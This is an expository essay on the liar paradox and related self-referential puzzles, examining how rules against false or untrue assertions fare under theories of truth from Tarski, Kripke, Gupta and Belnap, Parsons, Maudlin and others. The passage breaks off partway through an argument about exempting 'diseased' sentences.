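# Self-reference in rules that forbid an agent to make false statements

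## What does a rule against false statements forbid?

A rule against false statements forbids a speaker to say anything false. Parents teach children some version of it, courts impose one on witnesses, and several philosophers of language have proposed that such a rule is part of what it is to state a fact. Most of the time the rule applies to statements about ordinary matters, such as whether the shop is open or the train has left. It also applies when a speaker talks about the rule itself or about her own words, as in "I never say anything false", "the next thing I tell you will be true", or "what I am now saying is false".

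Philosophers have known since antiquity that some self-referential statements lead to contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), historians often credit Eubulides the Megarian, who lived in the fourth century BC, with discovering the liar paradox, the contradiction that follows from a statement that describes itself as untrue. Medieval logicians collected such statements under the name *insolubilia*, and modern logicians have built theories of truth around them. What the paradox means for a speaker who must not say anything false is a smaller question than what it means for truth, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly the rule forbids.

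### Sentences, assertions and lies

To assert a sentence is to put it forward as true, and a person can say a sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces this distinction to the logician Gottlob Frege, who separated the content of an utterance from its force. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting them. An actor who announces on stage that he is in the biology department is not telling the audience where he works. A speaker who follows a rule against false assertions can therefore still act in plays, quote a swindler's words, ask whether two and two make five, and suppose for the sake of argument that they do.

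Some cases are less clear. "Is not Switzerland a peace-loving nation?" is grammatically a question but is used to make an assertion, and a speaker who remarks with heavy irony on Switzerland's aggressive foreign policy is asserting roughly the opposite of what she says. In both cases the rule has to apply to whatever the speaker is putting forward as true, which a listener may have to work out.

Lying differs from making a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes to be false and intends the other person to believe it. The statement itself can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade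 is somewhere else, but the comrade really is in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has lied with a true statement. Conversely, a speaker who makes an honest mistake says something false without lying. A rule against false statements therefore forbids honest mistakes and permits Ibbieta's lie, which may be a reason to prefer a rule about belief or knowledge.

The paradoxes, though, depend on falsehood rather than lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that, despite its name, the puzzle has no essential connection with intentions or social norms. In *The Liar*, the philosopher of science Norton replaces "I am lying" with "This sentence is false" because the first version brings in a speaker and a setting, and with them a lot of ambiguity irrelevant to the problem.

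### Three rules about truth

The simplest version of the rule is the *no-falsehood rule*, which forbids an agent to assert anything false. The similar *truth-only rule* allows an agent to assert only what is true. The two rules are equivalent unless some statements are neither true nor false.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan imagine a man with no children who begs for money by saying "All my children need medical attention". He takes his statement to be neither true nor false, because there are no children for it to be about. If he is right, the no-falsehood rule permits the statement and the truth-only rule forbids it. Textbook logic, however, counts the statement as true, since no child is a counterexample, and then both rules permit it. An alternative is Norton's example, "The Loch Ness monster is a prehistoric plesiosaur", which seems wrong to call true and also odd to call false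 if there is no monster. The difference between the rules matters because many philosophers want to place the paradoxical statements in this gap between true and false. If they belong there, the truth-only rule forbids them and the no-falsehood rule doesn't.

A third version, the *exact truth rule*, forbids an assertion if it is not true, as the truth-only rule does, but also permits it if it is true. Suppose you have promised a friend not to tell anyone about her illness. "She is ill" is true, so the truth-only rule does not forbid you to say it, but it does not permit you to either. Philosophers who propose norms of assertion usually intend them to work like the truth-only rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a norm gives a condition that an assertion must meet, and an assertion that meets it may still be wrong on other grounds, because it betrays a confidence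 or insults somebody. The exact truth rule permits every truth, including the friend's illness, so it conflicts with any rule of secrecy.

| Rule | A false statement | A statement neither true nor false | A true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-falsehood rule | forbids | does not forbid | does not forbid |
| Truth-only rule | forbids | forbids | does not forbid |
| Exact truth rule | forbids | forbids | permits |

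### What a speaker's statements can refer to

A statement can refer to itself without causing problems. "I am speaking English" is true whenever anyone says it in English. "This sentence contains four words" is false, because it contains five. *Radical Anti-Disquotationalism* (Bacon, 2019) mentions emails that begin "I'm just sending you this message because...", which refer to themselves and clearly tell the reader something. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) gave the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short" and considered the result meaningful and true. In each case, one can find out whether the statement is true by counting words, listening, or looking at its length, without first knowing whether it is true.

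Two self-referring sentences lack this feature. A *liar sentence* says of itself that it is false or, in its strengthened form, that it is not true. A *truth-teller sentence* says of itself only that it is true. To find out whether either sentence is true, one would already have to know whether it is true. As Yablo (2015) explains in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, the two have opposite problems, since the liar sentence cannot consistently be either true or false, whereas the truth-teller can consistently be either. If we assume the truth-teller is true, then what it says is the case, and if we assume it is false, then what it says is not the case, so neither assumption leads to a contradiction.

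A statement about the rule can be much harder to evaluate when it also refers to itself. Anyone can check "My rule forbids me to assert falsehoods" by reading the rule. That isn't enough for "My rule forbids me to make this very statement", because whether the rule forbids the statement depends on whether the statement is true, which in turn depends on whether the rule forbids it.

A speaker may also refer to everything she says. "All my statements are in English" causes no problem, but general claims about truth can, even for careful people. Kripke retells a story in which Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell regarded this answer as the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. Kripke comments that Russell, of all people, had missed a paradox. If everything else Moore said was true, the answer cannot simply be false, because its falsehood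 would give Moore one false statement and so make the answer true.

A speaker can also make statements about her own next words. "My next sentence will be a question" is an ordinary prediction, except that the speaker can make it come true. But if she says "What I say next is true" and then "What I said just before is false", the two sentences together create the same paradox as a liar sentence. Neither refers to itself, but each refers to the other. Logicians call this the postcard paradox, after a version with one sentence on each side of a card. John Buridan had a structurally equivalent puzzle in the fourteenth century.

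A person can write a self-referential sentence without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Charles Parsons in which someone writes on a blackboard, "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true", without realising that he is in room 101.

### Four possible outcomes

A *consistent assignment* marks each statement in a set true or false so that every mark agrees with what the statement says. Sets of statements fall into four kinds, depending on whether they have a consistent assignment and what determines it.

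In ordinary cases, the facts determine whether a statement is true or false, even if the statement is itself about truth. In Kripke's account, we first mark statements that don't mention truth, such as "snow is white", according to the facts. We then mark the statements about truth that those marks decide, such as "'Snow is white' is true", and use the new marks to decide more, until no more can be decided. Kripke calls a statement that gets a value this way *grounded*. A statement can be grounded even if it is part of a circle. In Kripke's example, John Dean says that all of Richard Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each claim covers the other. But if Dean has made even one other remark about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false, and if Nixon's other remarks about Watergate are also all false, Dean's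 claim is true.

Norton imagines a courtroom in which the defence shouts "Everything the prosecution says is false!" and the prosecution shouts the same about the defence. If neither side says anything else, it is consistent to suppose that the defence is right and the prosecution wrong, or the reverse, and the facts don't settle which. The truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true", can likewise be consistently treated as true or as false, with no fact to decide between them.

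Some sets have no consistent assignment at all. The liar sentence is one, and the postcard is another. Norton also gives a ring of three sentences, each of which calls the next one false, with the last calling the first false. Start by marking the first sentence true and the marks have to alternate, so that on coming back round one must mark it false; start with false and one comes back to true. The same happens with ninety-nine sentences, or any odd number. (With an even number the marks alternate all the way round without a clash, and there are two consistent assignments.)

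A speaker cannot rule out paradox by avoiding sentences that look suspicious. In Kripke's best-known example, Jones makes an ordinary political remark, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". Suppose Nixon has said "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and his other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, his remark is true if and only if it is false. Neither man need know this. Kripke concludes that no test of grammar or meaning could filter out the paradoxical cases, because the same words are harmless when Nixon's record is slightly different.

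In the last and least familiar kind, the statements depend only on each other or themselves, so no outside fact settles them, yet only one assignment of truth values is consistent. Kripke's example amounts to "Either this sentence or its negation is true". It can't be false, because then its negation would be true, which would make the sentence true as well. Calling it true causes no conflict. The same happens with two speakers if Ann says "At least one of us is speaking falsely" and Ben says "Ann is speaking falsely". If Ann's statement were false, at least one of them would be speaking falsely, so it would be true. The only consistent assignment therefore makes Ann's statement true and Ben's false. Whether that is enough to make Ann's statement true is open to dispute. In Kripke's step-by-step procedure it never receives a value, because there is no outside fact to start from. A truth-only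 rule would forbid Ann to say it if the rule counts only grounded statements as true, but would let her if it accepts any uniquely consistent assignment.

Buridan's apparent proof that God exists uses a pair of sentences, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives as "God exists" and "None of the sentences in this pair is true". The only consistent assignment of truth values makes the first sentence true, but the same argument would "prove" that snow is black if the first sentence were "Snow is black". The argument shows only that if the first sentence is false, the pair has no consistent assignment. If the first sentence is in fact true, the second is false. A speaker makes Buridan's mistake if she assumes that her statements must have consistent truth values and infers a fact about the world from that assumption.

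### Keeping the rule by silence

Neither the no-falsehood rule nor the truth-only rule requires anyone to speak, so a speaker can always keep either one by staying silent. This is true even if the language contains paradoxical sentences, such as liar sentences, because a speaker can break either rule only by what she asserts.

Staying silent avoids a false statement only if the silence does not itself count as a statement. On the traditional definition of lying, nobody can lie merely by not making a statement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an exception for silence that works as an agreed signal. In the Californian case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions, and the court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. The silence also has to start early enough, because a speaker who announces "My next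 sentence will be a question" and never speaks again has already said something false.

A speaker can always obey a bare prohibition on false statements by staying silent, and the difficulties begin when somebody adds to it. If the rule also permits every true statement, it must classify every statement as permitted or forbidden, including those nobody makes. If the speaker also has a duty to answer, she can no longer stay silent. A duty to check each statement before making it can cause trouble when the check leads back to the statement itself. And if a speaker says that she never says anything false, her claim also covers the statement she has just made.

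## What should the speaker do with "What I am now saying is false"?

A speaker can avoid breaking her rule with "What I am now saying is false" by never saying it. Someone may still ask her whether the rule forbids the sentence, and why. The answers depend on which theory of truth one accepts. Under several theories, the sentence has a clear status, but it is hard for the speaker to state that status without breaking the rule.

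### The contradiction, line by line

Call the statement F. The argument relies on two ordinary inferences about truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *release* and *capture*. Release goes from "'Snow is white' is true" to "Snow is white", and capture goes the other way.

1. F is either true or false, like every other statement.
2. Suppose F is true.
3. Then, by release, what F says is the case. F says that F is false, so F is false.
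4. Suppose instead that F is false.
5. That is exactly what F says, so by capture F is true.
6. On either supposition F is both true and false, and line 1 leaves no third possibility. So F is both true and false.

In textbook logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If we accepted line 6 and kept the rest of our logic, we would have to call every statement true, and the truth-only rule would no longer exclude anything. So we have to reject some part of the argument.

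### A separate word "true" for each level

Alfred Tarski, a logician writing in the 1930s, concluded from the paradox that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. He used two languages instead. The object language has no word for its own truth. The metalanguage contains everything in the object language, plus a word "true" that applies only to object-language sentences. Discussing the truth of metalanguage sentences requires a third language, and so on. The object language contains no liar sentence, so a speaker of that language never has to decide what to do with one.

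English has only one word "true", so Tarski's idea needs adjusting before it applies to an English speaker. Kripke describes a defence on which every use of "true" has an unspoken number. "True₁" means roughly "is a true statement that does not itself involve truth", "true₂" applies to statements containing "true₁", and so on. Suppose we number "false" the same way and the speaker says "What I am now saying is false₁". Only statements without truth words can be false₁, and hers contains one, so she is wrong. Her statement is false₂, and a rule against false₂ statements forbids it. If she had said "What I am now saying is not true₁", she would have been right, for the same reason. Neither statement leads to a contradiction.

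The rule also contains the word "false", so it needs a number too. "Never say anything false₁" doesn't apply to "It is true₁ that the shop is open", because that statement itself contains "true₁". The speaker could adopt a separate rule for each level, or a single rule against saying anything false at any level. But once her language has the phrase "true at some level", she can say "What I am now saying is not true at any level", and the contradiction returns. Defenders of the levels have to say that such a phrase is impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that explaining why is a problem for all of them.

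Kripke objects that speakers usually couldn't choose the right number. Someone who says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false" needs a number higher than any that Nixon used. Nixon may have been talking about whether Dean told the truth, and Dean about whether somebody else did, so she doesn't know how high her number must be. If it is too low, her statement misses some of the utterances she meant. And if Dean and Nixon each call everything the other says false, each needs a higher number than the other, which is impossible, even though the facts often settle which of them is right.

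Tyler Burge, a philosopher of language, holds that "true" and "false" apply at whatever level makes the speakers' remarks in a conversation coherent. The speaker therefore doesn't have to choose a level, but she still faces the question of which level her rule is about, because on Burge's account a liar sentence that has no definite status at one level is true at a higher one.

### Working out truth in steps

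Kripke keeps a single word "true" and gives up line 1. His step-by-step procedure uses a list of truths and a list of falsehoods, both empty at the start. A sentence of the form "A is true" becomes true once A is on the list of truths, and false once A is on the list of falsehoods. Until then it has no value, and neither does its negation. Consider four sentences:

- (a) Snow is white.
- (b) Sentence (a) is true.
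- (c) Sentence (c) is true.
- (d) Sentence (d) is false.

On the first pass, (a) goes onto the list of truths because of the colour of snow. On the second pass, (b) joins it because (a) is now there. The third pass adds nothing, because (c) can go onto a list only if it is already on one, and the same holds for (d). Later passes add nothing either, so the process has reached what logicians call a *fixed point*. At the fixed point, every sentence has the same value as the statement that it is true, so capture and release both work. The truth-teller (c) and the liar (d) are ungrounded and have no value.

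Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap keep line 1 and treat truth as a concept with a circular definition. According to a review of Tim Maudlin's *Truth and Paradox* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they start with an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true. From this guess they work out which sentences ought to be true, use the answer as the next guess, and repeat forever. They call the result a *revision sequence*. The table compares the two procedures. The first value in each revision sequence is the initial guess.

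| Sentence | Kripke's construction | Revision, guessing that all four are false | Revision, guessing that all four are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) plain fact | true on the first pass | false, true, true, true… | true, true, true, true… |
| (b) report that (a) is true | true on the second pass | false, false, true, true… | true, true, true, true… |
| (c) truth-teller | no value | false, false, false, false… | true, true, true, true… |
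| (d) liar | no value | false, true, false, true… | true, false, true, false… |

The truth-teller keeps whatever value the first guess gave it, while the liar switches at every stage. The liar is never both true and false at the same stage, so no contradiction follows and classical logic still holds. Gupta and Belnap's theory is about truth rather than assertion, but one natural way to apply it to the truth-only rule is to let the speaker assert only sentences that eventually stay true whatever the first guess was. She may then assert (a) and (b), but not (c) or (d).

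### Neither true nor false, or both

In Kripke's construction the liar sentence is neither true nor false, so the truth-only rule forbids it but the no-falsehood rule allows it. Under the no-falsehood rule, a speaker may say "What I am now saying is false", and she may also assert its negation, which has no truth value either. She may even join the two with "and", because in the logic usually used with Kripke's construction, a conjunction of two sentences without truth values also lacks one. The no-falsehood rule therefore allows some contradictions, which gives anyone who wants to stop a speaker from contradicting herself a reason to prefer the truth-only rule.

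The logician Graham Priest takes the opposite view. He accepts line 6, so he holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, and he rejects the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. This reverses the verdicts, so that the no-falsehood rule forbids the sentence because it is false, and the truth-only rule does not forbid it, because it is true.

### The strengthened liar

Suppose the speaker instead says "What I am now saying is not true", and call this statement L. Treating L as neither true nor false no longer helps, because a statement that is neither true nor false is not true. If L is true, then by release it is not true, which is a contradiction. So L is not true. But L is the statement that L is not true, so by capture L is true. This contradiction follows without assuming that L is either true or false.

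Gaifman (1992) imagines a page on which line 1 reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true". We work out that this sentence cannot be true, write our conclusion on line 2, and find that we have written the same sentence again.

A speaker under the truth-only rule is in the same position when someone asks why she won't assert L. Her reason is that L is not true, but if she says "L is not true", she asserts L. Under the no-falsehood rule she could give this explanation, since on the gap view "L is not true" has no truth value and so is not false. The rule would also let her say "L is true", which isn't false on that view either.

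Kripke's theory faces the same problem as the speaker. It never counts L as true, but "L is not true" has no truth value in the language he constructs. Saying "L is neither true nor false" doesn't help either. If "A is true" and A are always interchangeable, then "A is not true" amounts to "not A", which amounts to "A is false". Likewise, "A is not false" amounts to "A is true". So anyone who says that L is neither true nor false in effect says that it is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a central problem for this approach is that it "cannot accurately state its own solution to the Liar".

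Some logicians reply that L's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" doesn't need to express. Others add a new term so they can say that L is not *determinately* true. But then a speaker can say "What I am now saying is not determinately true", and the argument starts again. Philosophers call this a *revenge paradox*, a new paradox that uses the notion introduced to solve the old one.

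### Has the speaker said anything?

Another possibility is that L says nothing. Bacon sets out the argument, which has two premises. The first is that if an utterance says that something is the case, the utterance is true if and only if that thing is the case. The second is that if L says anything, it says that L is not true. Together they imply that if L said anything, it would be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction, so L says nothing.

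On this view, a speaker who utters L has not made an assertion, so neither the no-falsehood rule nor the truth-only rule applies to her utterance. On the gap view, by contrast, she has asserted something that lacks a truth value and so has broken the truth-only rule.

Many who hold the view add that somebody else can say something true with the words "L is not true". The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains this as a small change in meaning. When people think about the original utterance, they begin to use "say" and "true" in a slightly wider sense, in which the same words do say something. If this is right, a speaker who says nothing by uttering L can afterwards explain herself truthfully by saying "L is not true". The rule would then have to apply to particular utterances, since the same sentence can say nothing on one occasion and something true on another.

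The explanation is hard to maintain, though, for a sentence like "This sentence does not express a true proposition", where a proposition is what a sentence says. If the sentence expresses no proposition, it doesn't express a true one, which is what it seems to say. Williamson accepts that the process never ends, because for each wider sense of "say", someone can construct a new sentence that says nothing in that sense.

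Bacon thinks the view that L says nothing fails because those who hold it cannot state it, and he blames the premise that if L says anything, it says that L is not true. He also argues that paradoxical sentences can be informative. Suppose you are in an unfamiliar room and see on the board "The only sentence on the board in room 101 is untrue". If you trust the writer, you can conclude that "Snow is white" is not the only sentence on the board in room 101. You can conclude this even if you are in room 101 yourself, and it is hard to see how you could learn it from a sentence that says nothing. Bacon concludes that people do say things with such sentences, although not the things one would expect. This is uncomfortable for a speaker trying to keep a rule about truth, because her utterance of L would count as an assertion, and she could not tell from her own words what she had asserted.

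### Denying without asserting

The speaker's difficulty would disappear if she could reject L without asserting that it is not true. Frege thought this was impossible. In his view, rejecting the claim that the accused was in Rome at the time of the murder is the same as accepting the claim that the accused was not in Rome then. Parsons (1984), in *Assertion, Denial, and the Liar Paradox*, disagrees. Someone who thinks that statements about Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore, have no truth value might say "Paul Bunyan is not bald" only to reject "Paul Bunyan is bald", without claiming that the negative statement is true.

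Parsons applies this to people who hold that L has no truth value. They want to say "L is not true", which their own theory counts as not true. He suggests understanding them as rejecting "L is true" rather than asserting its negation. They should also reject "L is not true", and rejecting both is not paradoxical if neither has a truth value.

Rejecting a sentence in this way also differs from having no opinion about it. Restall says in *Assertion, Denial and Non-classical Theories* that a person who is ignorant about a claim neither asserts nor denies it, whereas someone who thinks it falls into a gap should deny it when asked. So our speaker can answer "No" to "Is L true?" and "No" again to the follow-up "So L is not true?"

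But if "No" is not an assertion, a rule about assertions does not apply to it. The speaker could answer "No" to "Is the shop open?" while the shop was open, and claim to have kept her rule. Parsons's account can close this loophole. He describes a speaker's *testimony* as a pair of sets, the sentences she asserts and the sentences she rejects, and calls it coherent if all the sentences she asserts are true and none of those she rejects are. The first condition is the truth-only rule, and the second is a matching rule for denials. A speaker with a coherent testimony may reject L but may not assert L or its negation.

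Parsons then tries to construct a new paradox from denial. If a speaker denies the sentence "I deny this very sentence", she makes it true and so denies a truth. If she doesn't deny it, it is untrue, but she still cannot coherently deny it. This is odd but not contradictory, because whether she has denied a sentence is an ordinary fact about her.

Sentence C, "I do not assert this very sentence", is similar, since it is true only as long as she doesn't assert it. She can truthfully say "I do not assert C, and snow is white", provided that she never asserts C by itself. But if she then infers the first half and asserts it, she asserts C and makes it false. So a speaker who asserts only truths cannot safely assert everything that follows from them by elementary logic.

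Parsons's reply also depends on what "not" means. With a *choice negation*, "not A" has no value if A has none. With an *exclusion negation*, "not A" is true whenever A is false or has no value. If L contains an exclusion negation and "L is true" has no value, then "L is not true" is true, and Parsons concedes that the argument for a contradiction is then very hard to fault. A speaker who says "L is not true, for whatever reason" seems to want an exclusion negation. The reply works only if she has no way to express it.

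A further difficulty is that a person can deny only a whole sentence, whereas "not" can also occur inside a longer one. Someone who says "If L is not true, my rule forbids me to assert it" hasn't denied anything. The speaker cannot combine this conditional with a bare denial of "L is true" to conclude that her rule forbids her to assert L. To reach that conclusion, she must assert "L is not true", which denial was supposed to help her avoid. *Embedding Denial* presents the argument that a full account of denial needs an operator that can occur inside longer sentences. One can then construct a sentence that applies the operator to the sentence itself, which produces a "denier paradox".

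### Rejection as refusing to commit

In *Inferential Deflationism*, Incurvati and Schlöder develop a more recent theory that uses a weaker kind of rejection. Suppose someone asks "Is it the case that X will win the election?" and you answer "No! X or Y will win." You have refused to commit yourself to X's winning without saying that X will lose, so you can later assert that X will win without taking anything back. For Parsons, in contrast, asserting what you earlier rejected means changing your mind.

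Incurvati and Schlöder also hold that the argument for the contradiction fails because inferring a sentence from the statement that it is true can lose evidence. Suppose you know that Thomas writes one true sentence on his whiteboard every day. You then have good evidence that today's sentence is true. If the sentence is "It is raining", but you haven't seen the board or the weather, you have no evidence that it is raining. The inference does preserve commitment, because if someone shows you the board, you must either agree that it is raining or withdraw your claim that Thomas's sentence is true.

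The usual way to refute a claim is to assume it, derive a contradiction, and assert the claim's negation. Incurvati and Schlöder allow the last step only if every inference in the derivation preserves evidence. Deriving a contradiction from L uses inferences about truth, which do not preserve evidence, so it justifies only a refusal to commit to L. A similar derivation justifies a refusal to commit to L's negation. The speaker must therefore reject both, although Incurvati and Schlöder's logic still lets her assert "Either L or not L".

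This approach treats the strengthened liar in the same way as the simple one, but it restricts how the speaker can reason. She can no longer freely use proof by contradiction or reasoning by cases when truth is involved, and she cannot always replace "A is true" with A inside a longer sentence. Incurvati and Schlöder regard these restrictions as correct and argue that most everyday reasoning about truth still works under them.

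Incurvati and Schlöder's whiteboard example is less convincing as an explanation of the liar. Evidence is lost in the example because you don't know which sentence Thomas wrote, but the speaker knows which sentence L is. They answer that whether evidence is preserved depends on the general rule of inference, not on a particular use of it. They add that they are as entitled to draw a lesson from the paradox as those who infer from it that some sentences have no truth value. These replies give their diagnosis the same standing as its rivals, but they provide little independent reason to think that evidence is lost in the case of L.

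### Asserting what is not true

Maudlin's solution lets the speaker say outright that L is not true. According to the Notre Dame review, he starts from the idea that truth and falsity always come from the state of the world. Some sentences, which he calls *boundary sentences*, get their truth values directly from non-semantic facts (facts that don't involve truth or meaning). Any other sentence is true or false only if we can trace its value back to boundary sentences. Tracing the value of L only leads back to L, so L is neither true nor false.

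So far this resembles Kripke's account, but Maudlin separates what a speaker may assert from what is true. He forbids her to assert that an ungrounded sentence is true or that it is false, but permits her to assert that it is not true. She may therefore say "L is not true". This sentence is L itself, so her assertion is not true, as Maudlin accepts. She may not add "and what I have just said is true".

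A speaker who follows Maudlin's advice breaks the truth-only rule, since she asserts something she regards as not true. She doesn't break the no-falsehood rule, because L isn't false. A speaker can also end up asserting L while calling it untrue if she reasons in a formal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes KF, an axiomatic version of Kripke's theory that doesn't decide whether L holds. If release is added to KF, she can prove both L and that L is not true, so if she asserts what she can prove, she asserts a sentence she must also call untrue. If capture is added instead, she can prove both "L is true" and "not L", so she calls L true while asserting its negation.

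The reviewer objects that to assert something is to claim that it is true. Someone who asserts a claim agrees to use it as a premise and takes responsibility for showing that she is entitled to it, and it is hard to see how this differs from endorsing the claim as true. The objection matters here because people who rely on a speaker to follow the truth-only rule treat whatever she asserts as true. If she says "L is not true" and a listener asks whether that is true, Maudlin would have her say that it isn't, while continuing to assert it. The listener can then no longer believe something merely because she has asserted it.

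The reviewer also doubts Maudlin's starting point. Even if no non-semantic fact makes L true or false, L's self-reference might be the fact that makes "L is not grounded" true. On Maudlin's theory that sentence is ungrounded too, so the speaker may assert it but may not call it true. The same goes for "All true sentences are true", and in general she may not call the laws of logic true. She may even assert certain sentences from which one can derive a contradiction, such as one stating that a particular set of inference rules never leads from truth to untruth. Maudlin calls such results "a reasonable price to pay for clarity and consistency in semantics". The reviewer takes them as evidence against Maudlin's starting point and prefers Gupta and Belnap's theory.

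To follow Maudlin, the speaker would have to replace the truth-only rule with a rule about which assertions are permissible. She could then describe L correctly, but, as Maudlin admits, the sentence "This sentence is not permissible" creates a paradox for the new rule.

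## Can the speaker say which statements the rule allows?

A speaker who follows a rule about truth will sometimes need to say what the rule allows. If she says "My rule forbids me to tell you that two and two make five", her statement is true, and none of the three rules forbids it. A difficulty arises when she says that the rule does not allow the very statement she is making. Whether a contradiction follows depends largely on whether the rule only forbids statements or also permits them.

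### "This assertion is improper"

The philosopher Charlie Pelling discussed such a statement in an article for the journal *Analysis*, "A self-referential paradox for the truth account of assertion". The truth account makes truth the standard for a proper assertion. Pelling (2013), in *Paradox and the Knowledge Account of Assertion*, repeats his claim that assertions of the form "this assertion is improper" are paradoxical for that account. One can reconstruct the argument as follows, taking "improper" to mean that the rule does not permit the assertion:

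1. Suppose the rule permits the assertion.
2. The rule permits only true assertions, so the assertion is true.
3. It says that the rule does not permit it, so the rule does not permit it. This contradicts line 1.
4. So the rule does not permit the assertion.
5. That is exactly what the assertion says, so it is true.
6. The rule permits every true assertion, so it permits this one. This contradicts line 4.

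Under the exact truth rule, every line holds and the result is a contradiction. Calling the assertion neither true nor false doesn't remove the contradiction. An assertion with no truth value isn't true, so the rule does not permit it. But the assertion is that the rule does not permit it, so it would be true after all. The speaker can't avoid the contradiction by staying silent either, because the rule has to classify even statements that nobody makes.

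Under the truth-only rule, the argument stops at line 5, because this rule never gives permission. The speaker is left with a true statement that she may not make. She was in a similar position when she had promised not to mention her friend's illness. But her friend could release her from that promise, whereas nobody could permit her to say "This assertion is improper", because the permission would make it false.

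Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to be careful with the word "only". "You may say something only if it is true" is consistent. No set of permissions can satisfy "You may say anything true and nothing else", though it sounds like the same instruction. The same problem arises if another part of the code permits the speaker to do whatever the code does not forbid, because the truth-only rule then becomes the exact truth rule and line 6 holds again.

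Statements about the truth-only rule can still be paradoxical. Suppose the speaker says "The truth-only rule forbids this assertion". The rule forbids an assertion exactly when the assertion is not true, so she has in effect said "This assertion is not true", which is the strengthened liar. Leaving out the permission half of the rule doesn't solve this paradox, and she still needs some theory of truth to deal with it.

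### Who needs the permission half?

The exact truth rule allows rude or dangerous statements as long as they are true. *Stick To The Facts*, which defends truth as the standard for assertion, argues that this is no objection, because the standard is only for assessing an assertion as an assertion. In its example, an axe-wielding killer asks a father where his sons are. The father should not answer truthfully that they are in the bedroom, but that answer would meet the standard because it is true. His reasons for keeping quiet belong to a different assessment.

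Pelling makes a similar point about the rule that one should assert only what one knows. He says the two-way version is arguably as plausible as the one-way version once we separate this kind of propriety from politeness and relevance. So the paradox affects a view that philosophers have reasons to hold. Someone writing instructions for a speaker needs that view less, because instructions usually have to specify what she may do all things considered, which depends on more than truth.

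### Maudlin's permissibility paradox

Maudlin lets a speaker assert that the liar sentence is not true, even though that assertion is itself untrue, so he needs rules for which assertions are permissible. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a sentence stating that a given set of rules does not permit that very sentence. Because the sentence is true exactly when the rules do not permit it, they must either permit a falsehood or forbid a truth.

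The same result holds if the rules are a printed list of every sentence the speaker may assert. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not on the list". If the printer includes it, the list contains a falsehood, and if he leaves it out, the list omits a truth. Neither choice leads to a contradiction, because the sentence has an ordinary truth value that anyone can find out by reading the list. But the printer cannot produce a list that contains every truth and no falsehoods. The exact truth rule requires such a list, so Pelling's sentence refutes it.

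A cautious drafter would leave "This sentence is not on the list" off the list of allowed statements, and accept that the speaker then can't say it even though it is true. The same happens with "Snow is white, and this sentence is not on the list", which is false if it is listed and true if it isn't, and with any other truth in place of "Snow is white". But the truths lost this way are all about the list, and the speaker can still say that snow is white.

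Maudlin accepts that no rules can avoid the problem. He writes that "defeat is not dishonor when it is logically unavoidable", and that we at least understand why we cannot avoid it. The reviewer considers this the worst difficulty for Maudlin's theory and doubts that defeat is inevitable, because Gupta and Belnap's revision theory seems to have fewer serious problems with the strengthened liar.

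This complaint is stronger against Maudlin's theory of truth than against his claim about permissibility. A speaker who adopts the revision theory can still consider the sentence "My rule does not permit this sentence". If her rule permits it, the rule permits a falsehood, and if her rule doesn't, it fails to permit a truth. So even with a better theory of truth, a rule can't permit all and only the truths about its own permissions.

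Bacon (2014), in *Can The Classical Logician Avoid The Revenge Paradoxes?*, repeats an objection by Priest to Maudlin's rules. Priest finds it arbitrary that a speaker may not assert a simple ungrounded sentence, such as "The liar sentence is true", but may assert its negation. He holds that "truth is the aim of assertion" and that without this connection it is unclear why we should assert anything. Bacon adds that Maudlin returned to the paradoxes of assertability in 2007 but had to give up his theory of assertability to deal with them.

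Keeping assertion tied to truth also has a drawback. *Field's Logic of Truth* points out that Kripke's procedure, in its standard version, never counts "Every true sentence is true" as true. A speaker who follows Kripke and asserts only what she regards as true therefore cannot assert even that sentence.

### Sorting statements into good and bad

A drafter might instead add the exemption "This rule does not apply to paradoxical statements." Philosophers often make similar exemptions. Bacon gives the example of Paul Horwich, whose theory of truth consists of claims of the form "'p' is true if and only if p", except those that lead to the liar paradox. Bacon proves that no exemption of this kind can do everything we would want it to do.

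We can call the sentences outside the exemption *healthy* and the rest *diseased*. "Healthy" can stand for "grounded", "stable", "not paradoxical" or any other label that divides all sentences into two groups. Ordinary reasoning about truth should work for healthy sentences, so a healthy sentence should be true if and only if what it says is the case. This is the *healthy-sentence principle*. Let G be the sentence "This sentence is either diseased or not true".

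1. Suppose G is healthy. Then, by the principle, G is true if and only if it is either diseased or not true.
2. If G is true, it must be diseased or not true. We have supposed that it is healthy, so it is not true. So G cannot be true.
3. But if G is not true, then it is either diseased or not true, so by the principle it is true. This is a contradiction.
4. So G is diseased.
5. It follows that G is either diseased or not true. But this conclusion is G itself.

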